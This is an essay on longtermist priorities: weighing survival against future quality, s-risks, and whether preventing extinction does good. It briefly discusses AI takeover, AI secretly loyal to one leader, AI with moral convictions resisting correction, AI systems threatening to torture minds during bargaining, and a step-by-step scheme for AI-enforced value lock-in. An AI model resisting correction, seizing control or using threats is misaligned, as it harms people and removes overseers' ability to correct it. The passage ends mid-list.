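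Because of the cut-off, a planner can't get *S* by subtracting her p(doom) from 100 per cent. An AI takeover lowers *S* if it leads to a future worth 0.05 per cent of the best one, but lowers *F* if that future is worth 2 per cent. Futures full of suffering also lower *F*, because their value is far below zero rather than close to it. MacAskill and Trammell admit that dividing takeovers this way is unintuitive. They considered separating human-controlled futures from the rest, but found the boundary too blurry.

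In the invented example with five outcomes, *S* is 80 per cent. The futures in which civilisation survives, including the one with vast suffering, contribute 6.5 + 14 − 1 = 19.5 to expected value, so *F* is 19.5 / 0.8, or about 24 per cent.

### What a percentage point is worth

In their main illustration, MacAskill and Trammell set *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent, which makes the future worth 0.08. Raising *S* by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising *F* by one point gives 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, eight times as much. In general, a point of *F* is worth *S*/*F* times as much as a point of *S*.

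They prefer to compare cuts in the two shortfalls, 1 − *S* and 1 − *F*. A 1 per cent cut in the shortfall of *S* raises *S* by 0.2 percentage points and is worth 0.0002. A 1 per cent cut in the shortfall of *F* raises *F* by 0.9 percentage points and is worth 0.0072, or 36 times as much. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gets the same ratio by comparing complete solutions. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while perfecting the surviving futures would add 72 per cent. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

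The first four rows of the table use MacAskill and Trammell's figures, and the last two are for someone who thinks survival is very unlikely.

| S | F | Value of a point of F, in points of S | Value of a 1% cut in the shortfall of F, relative to the same cut for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
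| 5% | 1% | 5 | 5.2 |

For *S* = 99 per cent and *F* = 1 per cent, the gains from the two cuts are 0.000001 and 0.009801. Both figures are a hundred times too large in the published table, but their ratio of 9,801 is right.

When *S* is 5 per cent and *F* is 50 per cent, raising *S* by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as raising *F* by one. This is why people with a high p(doom) tend to put survival first. But even if the chance of survival is only 5 per cent, raising *F* by a point is worth more if we expect a surviving future to achieve only 1 per cent of what it could.

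The ratios also depend on how good the best feasible future is. Suppose planners discover that it is twice as good as they had thought. *F* falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the ratio rises from 36 to 76, but no project does more good than before. A treaty that would have raised *F* by one point now raises it by half a point, but each point is worth twice as much. To compare projects, planners have to estimate how much each would change *S* or *F*.

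### Replacements and rescued worlds

MacAskill and Trammell make two adjustments that reduce the value of raising *S*. The first accounts for civilisations that might replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no species did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50 per cent, the region stays empty in only a quarter of the cases in which humans die out. Preventing human extinction is then worth 75 per cent less than it first appears, provided the replacements would be as good as humanity.

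This discount applies more to pandemics than to AI takeover. AI systems that had taken over would probably keep building their own civilisation, leaving no room for another species. They might also occupy space that aliens would have put to good use. A worthless AI civilisation would then have a strongly negative value, and so would count as survival under the model's definitions. To avoid winning the argument by relabelling the prevention of takeover as work on *F*, MacAskill and Trammell measure value for this comparison from a baseline in which worthless AI has already spread through space.

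Aliens also lower *F*. If they would use the same space about as well as a mediocre human civilisation, a mediocre one adds little by getting there first, but an excellent one still adds a lot.

The second adjustment is that a world in need of rescue is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The average *F* is 10 per cent. But a world that needs rescuing has a 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95 per cent chance of being badly run. Its expected *F* is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it would be at the average *F*.

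That calculation assumes that the project prevents the same share of catastrophes in both states. If it lowered the risk by one percentage point in each, the worlds it saved would have an average *F* of 10 per cent, and no adjustment would be needed. The effect is milder in the invented example. Alignment research raised *S* by 2.5 points, which would be worth 0.61 if the rescued futures were of average quality, but the gain was only 0.25 because those futures were mediocre.

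MacAskill and Trammell also describe a reason to expect rescued worlds to be better than average. Algorithms much more efficient than any now known may be possible. If so, AI could become dangerous faster, but each unit of computing power could also produce more value once the danger had passed. They find this argument less convincing and acknowledge that the question is debatable.

### Why might surviving futures fall far short?

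The case for working on *F* is strongest if *F* is low. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve even half the value of the best feasible one. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments, and even the victims often did not see these as wrong. People today disagree about which present practices are catastrophic, but on many moral views at least one is, such as factory farming, abortion or restrictive borders.

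A rich, peaceful and free society could make an equally large mistake. It might stay in one solar system when it could have filled billions of galaxies with happy lives. It might treat digital minds as property. It might create blissful beings with no knowledge or friendships, which would be a mistake if pleasure is not all that matters. Its members may never notice the mistake, particularly if their ancestors designed them to be content.

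In the essay's toy model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. That is about 6.5 per cent of the score of an exceptionally good future at the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48.

The result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the same five factors, the average future would score 0.5 and a future at the 99.9th percentile would score 0.87, so *F* would be about 58 per cent. With *S* at 80 per cent, raising *F* by one percentage point would then be worth only as much as raising *S* by 1.4 points. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If all five always matched, perhaps because one government decided them all, their product would average 0.17 instead of 0.03.

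A critical review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls it a major mistake to limit the factors to values above zero, since civilisation could easily produce a future worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two of them would multiply to a positive value. The review also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Work on *F* would then be the better choice even if extremely difficult. But nobody knows how many factors there are, so the toy model is weak evidence about how low *F* is.

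Another difficulty is that moral theories disagree about how good a modest utopia is, such as the one with a hundred billion happy and free people. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who thinks three theories equally likely. On one, value keeps growing with the size of civilisation, and this utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the other two, there is a limit to how good a future can be, and the utopia is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so she would put *F* above half if she expected this utopia.

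Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the average relies on an assumption they consider arbitrary, that the same amount is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future under all three theories. The methods they find more plausible give more influence to the theory without a limit, and so produce a lower *F*. They draw no strong conclusion because such comparisons are very hard to make.

Some theories that limit how much value is possible are also hard to satisfy. Suppose a theory counts good and bad things separately, with equal limits on each, and a single thriving star system achieves more than half of the possible good. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy could then lose more than half the possible value if its suffering added up to one star system's worth.

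### Could people find the narrow target?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether future people would aim for the best futures and reach them. Even if very few possible futures are that good, people could reach one by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Future people could reach the best futures by coming to agree about what is good, or by trading despite their disagreements.

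Today's moral agreement is a poor guide to whether people will agree later. People with different values all want health and wealth because these help with nearly any goal. Once technology supplies both, they will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might turn herself into a being that feels nothing but bliss, which would appal someone who values achievement. AI advisers could correct factual errors and let people reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, but people with different starting points could disagree more the longer they reflect.

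Assuming that there is a correct morality also does not help much, because people who learned it might find it so alien that they would refuse to act on it. If there is none, people have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. There is also little sign so far that great wealth makes people much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

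Trade is more promising. One group might want an idyllic Milky Way, while another wants to create as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. It also makes extortion possible, since a group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless another group pays. And if a few people hold all the power, those with the best values may have nothing to bargain with.

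In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put *F* below 1 per cent. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after hearing some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after studying them further. If *S* is 80 per cent, a one-point increase in *F* is worth between 8 and 16 points of *S* under his latest estimate, down from more than 80 under his first.

### Do improvements last?

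Many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, object that only extinction is permanent. A reform might improve the next century, but wars, inventions and new generations will eventually erase its effects.

The objection would also undermine most alignment research, because an AI civilisation could last too. To show that preventing a takeover helps the far future, a planner has to predict that human rule would lead to better results than AI rule. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that someone willing to make that prediction has no strong reason not to compare, say, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

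MacAskill's main answer is that AI makes lock-in possible. He describes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the system's goal.
2. It gives the system control of the police and army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
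4. It regularly restarts the original version to check that later ones have kept the same goal.

Other technologies would remove the usual causes of change. Leaders might live indefinitely or copy their own minds, and a regime could design citizens who support it. A government would not need all these technologies at the start. If it could secure its power for 10 years, it might use that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and then 40.

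Space settlement could make the first division of resources permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first can keep them. Sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so the race to claim them could begin soon after AI transforms industry. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that a power that dominated Earth would still have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That would rule out permanent control, but a bad arrangement could still last until then.

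The philosopher Christian Tarsney develops the worry about fading effects into what he calls the epistemic challenge to longtermism. His models include later events that cancel the effects of present actions. Suppose a reform has a one-in-1,000 chance of being undone each year. It lasts about 1,000 years on average, and the chance that it survives for 10,000 years is less than 0.005 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that AI enforcement makes it last for 100 million years, its expected duration rises to about a million years, nearly all of it from the AI enforcement scenario.

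Tarsney found that the case for prioritising the far future looks strong if one maximises expected value, but that on some views of the world it relies on tiny chances of enormous gains. Appealing to lock-in avoids this problem only if lock-in is reasonably likely, which MacAskill thinks it is. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgement, and it depends on AI soon becoming capable enough to enforce laws and transform industry. Someone who doubts that AI will soon be that capable has much less reason to think a reform would last.

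Even a permanent change is worth pursuing only if planners can tell whether it will be for the better. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the worry that nobody can tell, because an action's unforeseen effects may outweigh the intended ones. An AI-enforced treaty might prevent wars for a million years, but it might also preserve a moral error for that long. Lock-in makes cluelessness more troubling because later generations could not correct a mistake. This is a reason to favour actions that leave important decisions open over those that commit civilisation to a particular vision.

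### What would a planner fund?

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes interventions of both kinds. MacAskill presents them as ideas for further research and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

One aim is to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or a few people could have sole access to the best AI tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, and they could buy military AI from several suppliers. Companies could restrict access to their systems, even for senior executives.

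Alignment researchers could work on what values AI should have, as well as on making it follow instructions. An AI adviser with good character might challenge a president's selfish plan. If an AI took over anyway but cared somewhat about people, it might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and build something worthwhile elsewhere. Giving AI such values may conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, because an AI with moral convictions may resist changes to them.

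Decisions about digital minds could affect the vast majority of future beings. People may mistreat digital minds on an enormous scale if they can own them as they now own software. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber human voters and control every election. MacAskill doesn't know what a good compromise would look like, but he wants people to discuss AI welfare and the economic and political rights of AI before habits become hard to change. He expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights. But granting AI systems too many rights too early could make it easier for humans to lose control.

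Space law is a smaller field, so a few people might influence it. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. New treaties could require international agreement before anyone makes claims beyond the solar system. Stricter rules on space resources might take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's.

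Other proposals would delay irreversible decisions. Laws on AI rights or space could expire unless legislators renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with interim agreements and adopted definitive ones about nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Slowing AI development would delay many decisions at once. A country far ahead of its rivals could slow down without being overtaken, but its lead would also increase the danger that one government ends up ruling everyone.

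### Can anyone raise F?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would produce. People who want to reduce existential risk can appeal to self-interest. MacAskill and Trammell use the American government's figure of about $10 million per life to calculate that Americans would in principle pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Hardly anyone cares as much about who should own distant galaxies, which makes work on *F* more neglected but also makes support for it harder to win.

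Technical work on *S* can often go ahead without broad agreement. For example, a foundation can stockpile protective equipment, and a company can pay for alignment research. But AI rights and space treaties require laws, often international ones, and some people would lose money or power under them. Many of these decisions also come later, when AI may do the relevant research far better than people can now. New fields take years to become useful, so work on these issues looks more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

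MacAskill and Trammell's estimates imply a stronger conclusion than the one they draw. They think the shortfall in *F* is about 100 times as large a problem as the shortfall in *S*, and guess that it is 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. If these last two factors cancel, as they suggest, work on *F* is about 100 times as valuable as work on *S*. Combining the extremes gives a range from 10 to 1,000. Yet they say only that work on *F* is at least comparable in priority to work on *S*. Their caution is reasonable, since they trust the tractability estimate least.

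They doubt that work on *F* could be thousands of times less tractable. If each doubling of effort solves a tenth of an ordinary problem, a problem ten times harder would need about 1,000 times the effort for the same progress. Problems that seem at all solvable rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. This reasoning assumes that effort helps at least a little. If some proposals do harm, as MacAskill expects, their tractability is negative.

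MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety most persuasive. They were once very sceptical that anyone could reduce the risk of AI takeover, and donors had almost nowhere to give except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Research and new organisations later turned AI safety into a field with dozens of places to work or donate. The comparison is most convincing for AI character, because researchers can already change and test the values of existing models. Space lawyers can start with asteroid mining, but they won't be able to test rules for other star systems before countries or companies begin to claim those systems.

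## Could some AI outcomes be worse than extinction, and how much should they weigh?

MacAskill and Trammell's model assumes that futures in which civilisation survives are, on average, better than extinction. Some AI-run futures could still be worse than an empty universe, for example if they contained trillions of digital minds that suffer without relief and cannot die. How much a planner should weigh such futures depends on how likely they are, how much suffering they would contain, and how much happiness, if any, could make up for it.

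### What counts as an s-risk?

An s-risk must involve astronomical suffering that is also large relative to the suffering otherwise expected. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) adds that this comparison covers only suffering that people's actions can affect, so it excludes suffering in galaxies that nobody can influence.

Gloor compares two futures. In "business as usual", today's world continues indefinitely, with its factory farms and extreme poverty, and suffering stays on Earth. In "astronomical suffering", a civilisation settles space and fills it with miserable beings. Gloor gives each a probability of 10 per cent for the sake of argument. If astronomical suffering contains a million units of suffering and business as usual contains one, expected suffering is about 100,000 units, and business as usual is far too small to be an s-risk. Turning every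 business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation, while moving one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual would prevent about 10,000.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about.

- *Incidental* s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal. An AI system that wants to predict how alien civilisations behave might simulate the evolution of life on millions of planets, in such detail that the simulated animals feel hunger and fear. Removing the pain could make the forecasts less accurate, so a system indifferent to suffering would leave it in.
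- *Agential* s-risks involve someone who causes suffering on purpose. A sadistic dictator might use obedient AI to stay in power forever and torture digital copies of his enemies. Two rival AI systems might each threaten to torture minds that the other cares about, and carry out the threat when bargaining fails.
- *Natural* s-risks arise without anyone's intervention. Animals on many other planets may be starving or dying of disease. A spacefaring civilisation's AI might work out how to help them safely, but its members might refuse because they prefer nature undisturbed.

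An AI could also end up seeking suffering because of a mistake in training. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them instead. An AI with an arbitrary goal would probably be indifferent to suffering. But if its developers had almost succeeded in teaching it to prevent suffering, it would treat suffering as important, and a similar bug could be disastrous. Researchers call this a "near miss".

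A permanent AI tyranny that fills the galaxy with misery would be both an s-risk and an existential catastrophe. Most people would not call a vast and mostly happy civilisation an existential catastrophe, even if 1 per cent of its people suffered terribly. Someone who gives suffering enough weight would see this future as worse than nothing, and would call it an existential catastrophe if she defines the term as a drastic loss of expected value.

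One reader on the EA Forum objected to classing s-risks as existential risks. In practice, most people use "existential risk" to mean extinction or permanent disempowerment. They might agree that the term includes s-risks but still leave them out of their plans.

### Probability, scale and exchange rate

The weight of a bad future in an expected-value calculation is a product of three numbers:

weight = probability × amount of suffering × exchange rate

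The exchange rate between happiness and suffering is a value judgement, while the other two inputs are factual.

In the invented example with five outcomes, where flourishing is worth 100, work against the worst conflicts becomes the best choice once vast suffering is worse than −300. Survival as a whole remains worth having until vast suffering is worse than −2,050, because mediocre survival and flourishing contribute 20.5 to expected value and vast suffering has a probability of 1 per cent. A planner who puts vast suffering at −1,000 should therefore make preventing it her priority and still want civilisation to survive.

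Two planners could both value the bad future at −2,050 for different reasons. The first might expect it to contain as much suffering as the flourishing future contains happiness, but count each unit of suffering 20.5 times. The second might count suffering and happiness equally, but expect 20.5 times as much suffering as the first does. Evidence about the size of future populations could change the second planner's mind but not the first's.

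The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than creating suffering. But Gloor points out that many separate routes lead to such a future, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.1 per cent each give a combined probability of nearly 1 per cent. Gloor also doubts that a fairly peaceful recent past is reassuring. If the severity of disasters follows a power law, a few extreme events cause most of the harm, so decades without one are weak evidence that the next few decades will be safe. These arguments show that s-risks deserve attention, but not how probable they are.

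New technology has already increased the scale of suffering once. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Space settlement could support far larger populations, especially of digital minds. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could feel anything, but Gloor thinks even a 5 per cent chance would matter a great deal because there could be so many of them. At that probability, a trillion programs would count as 50 billion sentient ones in expectation.

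Many people feel that the worst pain is much stronger than the greatest joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation. A predator can destroy an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can improve them as much in so short a time, so evolution would have favored more extreme pain than joy. Engineers could perhaps design minds whose joys are as intense as the worst human agonies. Gloor describes another interpretation, on which creating happiness is never as morally urgent as preventing extreme suffering, however intense the happiness. Introspection cannot settle the matter, since nobody has experienced the most intense joy or suffering possible.

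Some people reject the idea of an exchange rate for the worst suffering. In a post by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, Aaron Bergman argues that no amount of happiness could justify a week of the worst possible torture. One counterargument is that people seem to make such trades already. Someone who walks to a shop, for example, accepts a slightly higher chance of being kidnapped and tortured for a modest benefit. Bergman replies that people reason badly about tiny probabilities, so their habits are weak evidence of what a rational person would accept. If he is right, no finite exchange rate exists and the formula cannot be applied. Any chance of such torture could then outweigh every good future, which many people would consider a reason to reject his view.

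### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. An upside-focused value system mainly recommends bringing about very good futures. Gloor's test case is a "flawed paradise" in which most lives are happy but 1 per cent of people live in constant misery. On upside-focused views, this future is close to the best one. On weakly downside-focused views, it is about as good as today's world continuing indefinitely, and on strongly downside-focused views it is much worse.

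Because the terms describe the priorities a view leads to in practice, someone can be downside-focused for factual reasons alone. Suppose a planner thinks happiness and suffering matter equally. She can spend her budget on lowering the probability of a future worth −100 by 0.05 percentage points, or on raising the probability of one worth +100 by 0.01 points. In both cases, the alternative is an empty future, worth 0. The first option gains 0.05 in expected value and the second gains 0.01, so her view is downside-focused. If the two shifts were swapped, the same values would make her upside-focused. Even someone who counted suffering three times as heavily would then choose to make the good future more likely, because 0.05 is more than 3 × 0.01.

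Preventing suffering might be easier, partly because few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be available. Avoiding a particular kind of extreme suffering may also require only one change, whereas a utopia needs many things to go right. For instance, keeping AI systems from developing vengeful goals might be easier than aligning them completely with human values. However, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, so their probability can't be reduced by as much.

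Gloor estimates that a view is clearly downside-focused if it treats extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as the best happiness. At lower ratios, priorities depend on the details. In the invented example, a ratio of three to one was enough, but only because it assumed that one project could remove nearly a third of the risk of vast suffering.

### The infernotopia argument

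*Beyond Existential Risk* presents an argument that survival could be bad in expectation even if the worst futures are almost impossible. The argument begins with "common-sense infernotopia", a future in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

1. Goodness has a ceiling. Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy and free people, is already close to the best possible future.
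2. Badness has no floor. However bad an infernotopia is, a much bigger one would be at least twice as bad.
3. Civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems. A future that used all of them to produce as much badness as possible would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best future is above it.
4. If the chance of that future is more than about 1 in 10²², the expected value of survival is negative. At a chance of 1 in 10²¹, for example, the expected loss is 10 times the value of the best future.

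MacAskill and Assadi use this argument against people who defend Maxipok by appealing to a ceiling on value. They don't conclude that extinction would be good.

To support the second premise, they imagine someone who can either let an infernotopia happen or create a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before then or make the infernotopia ten times larger. If ten times larger means ten times as bad, she should create the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. The essay gives the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, which is the right limit for the chance of the larger infernotopia. If she thought the larger infernotopia was only twice as bad, the chance of a painless end would need to be just over 50 per cent.

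It is hard to deny that a future gets worse as the amount of suffering in it grows. If there were a limit on how bad a future could be, then beyond some point torturing another trillion beings would make almost no difference. Still, such a limit would greatly weaken the argument. If the worst future were only 1,000 times as bad as the best one is good, its probability would have to be about 0.1 per cent to give survival a negative expected value.

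The ceiling is easier to reject. Without it, a wonderful civilisation spread over 10²² star systems could be as far above zero as the worst future is below. The answer would then depend on which is more likely and how much good it takes to offset a given amount of bad. People also adopt a ceiling partly to stop tiny chances of enormous gains from controlling their decisions. Without a floor as well, a 1-in-10²² chance of an enormous loss can still control them. Anyone who dislikes that result has a reason to add a floor, give up the ceiling, or stop relying on expected value when probabilities are this small.

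MacAskill and Assadi expect that a few future actors might try to make things as bad as possible, and nobody has grounds for putting the chance that one succeeds below the threshold of 1 in 10²². Less extreme hells would also be enough, because if 1 per cent of the reachable star systems were hellish, the threshold would rise only to about 1 in 10²⁰.

A forum reader replied that vast numbers of beings would not live in misery if they could end their lives, except where suffering is inflicted as a threat against people who care about it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, use similar evidence about today's people, noting that suicide accounts for only 1.7 per cent of deaths in the United States. But evolution, religion and love for their families can keep miserable people alive. The reply also assumes that the sufferers are able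 to end their lives. A company might not let its digital workers delete themselves, and a simulated animal would not know that it could. The reply is therefore a reason to expect decent lives for powerful beings, but it gives little reason to expect them for powerless ones.

### Does preventing extinction do good?

People also disagree about whether survival is good on average, even setting aside outcomes as extreme as infernotopia. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk are good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, and roughly neutral on some. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a 2021 critique, which Pilz and colleagues recommend, that the case is not robust and that other work on the long-term future is more promising.

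Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's mix of humans and animals spreading through space. Their model doesn't settle whether this future would be good, because there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human, and the result depends on how much each animal counts. The future is good if welfare counts in proportion to the number of neurons and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much under the first rule and a thousandth as much under the second.

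Their main argument is that future agents who deliberately create good lives should control more resources than those who deliberately create bad ones. Some agents may share the values we would hold after careful reflection. Others may have unrelated goals, but very few should have exactly opposite ones, because there are so many other things to want. Minds designed for happiness would also produce much more of it than working minds would as a side effect.

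This argument is strong on a view that weighs happiness and suffering equally. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a powerful AI optimises the future for good, making it worth +1,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance that one optimises it for bad, making it worth −1,000. Together, these two outcomes add 20 − 1 = 19 to expected value. The total would be negative if suffering counted more than 20 times as much as happiness.

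DiGiovanni's strongest reply is that people can cause suffering without intending to. Someone in 1921 who predicted a century of moral progress would have been badly wrong to infer that humans would cause less suffering, because factory farming was about to expand. Farmers could cause this suffering without being cruel, just by wanting to produce meat cheaply. Future people may treat digital minds the same way.

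He also argues that good futures may be harder to create than bad ones. Many people think a good life needs knowledge, friendship and freedom as well as pleasure, whereas intense pain is terrible by itself. A future that gets only some of these things right could contain little value and a great deal of suffering.

Digital minds are central to both cases. Evolved animals may feel pain more intensely than pleasure, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that designed minds need not. Creators who cared even slightly about these minds would probably give them good lives. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because nobody knows how hard it would be to design useful minds that suffer little. Slight concern is enough if this is easy, but some owners will not do it if it is hard.

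Survival may also give later generations the option not to settle space if that would do more harm than good. But they would have to be wise, unselfish and well coordinated to use it this way, and such people would probably make space settlement go well anyway. A misaligned AI or a cruel dictator would not stop for moral reasons. The option therefore has little value in the worst futures, as the title of *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* suggests. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model, the option is worth 0.07 when the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Gloor thinks it deserves more weight from those who consider upside-focused views reasonably likely to be right, partly because later generations will know more.

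Extinction would prevent suffering in space only if nobody else settled there. If there is a 50 per cent chance that aliens or another species on Earth would settle space in our place, human settlement would do less expected harm than extinction if their settlement would be more than twice as bad as ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humans to be closer to our considered values than other civilisations would be. DiGiovanni doubts there is evidence that the difference is large enough to meet that threshold.

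The cause of extinction matters too. An AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself and might create suffering minds in the process. Preventing that can appeal to people on both sides. Gloor estimates that catastrophes from biotechnology or nuclear war have an 80 to 93 per cent chance of only delaying space settlement, because survivors would rebuild. Preventing all of them would make space settlement slightly more likely, but it would also avoid a recovery that might leave the world with worse values and more conflict.

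As part of an exercise in criticising popular views, Pilz and colleagues argued that reducing extinction risk could do harm, and then gave their own opinions. Three of the five thought that reducing it was more likely than not to be good on balance, and one put the chance at 50 per cent. Bergman put it at only 30 per cent for a hypothetical button that lowered extinction risk and changed nothing else, but at 75 per cent for real projects taken together, mostly because AI alignment also reduces s-risks. None of them had much background in the subject, so their opinions matter less than Bergman's distinction between survival alone and the work people do to secure it.

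All these calculations measure the value of survival by the lives it would lead to. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a recent view that humanity's existence is also valuable in itself. On that view, extinction would destroy something of value even if future suffering outweighed future happiness, though a planner would still have to weigh that loss against the suffering.

### Why not cause extinction?

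Gloor says that people who prioritise preventing suffering should not increase extinction risk. His main reason is cooperation. Most people want humanity to continue, and he thinks morality includes respecting other people's goals as well as caring about suffering. If one group tried to end civilisation and another tried to save it, much of their effort would cancel out. People with different values can instead work together to prevent future suffering without destroying future happiness.

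Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that suffering should take priority still has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and extinction would be irreversible. DiGiovanni adds that violent attempts to cause extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. A failed attempt could also leave survivors in a more brutal world, making s-risks more likely.

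These replies do not answer an older objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that morality requires only minimising suffering. The objection, known as the world-destruction argument, is that the theory must be false because it implies that anyone who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. Cooperation and uncertainty are reasons not to try this in the real world, but they don't explain why it would be wrong if success were certain.

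The philosopher Simon Knutsson, in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being was greater, traditional utilitarians would have to approve. An AI replacing humanity with blissful digital minds could be such a case. Knutsson concludes that the argument gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

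His reply works as a comparison between these theories, but it doesn't defend either against people who think killing everyone would be wrong whatever the total. They can reject both theories and still give great weight to preventing s-risks, because a downside-focused view can include a rule against killing.

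## Which interventions does a focus on preventing suffering favour?

Preventing vast suffering without ending humanity requires changing what happens in futures that contain minds. Researchers have proposed stopping AI systems from fighting and threatening one another, preventing cruelty in AI systems, keeping cruel people out of power, protecting digital minds, and designing AI to fail harmlessly. Someone concerned only with human survival would see little value in most of this work and would sometimes consider it harmful.

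### Conflict and threats between AI systems

AI systems might go to war even if they would all prefer a settlement. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before learning that their demands total 120 per cent. To win, either side might then torture minds that the other cares about.

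The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, wants AI systems to use *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they began with. For example, two AI systems could agree that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

Another example is a *surrogate goal*, which Caspar Oesterheld first proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with Bob, whose AI agent negotiates for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning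 $100 as about her buying the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out this threat. In an s-risk case, the original threat might be to torture digital minds.

Alice has to believe that the agent really has this goal. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if the agent treats both alike, so Bob might make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original one.

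Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave like Bob's agent. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. They tried four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, to make the two responses match
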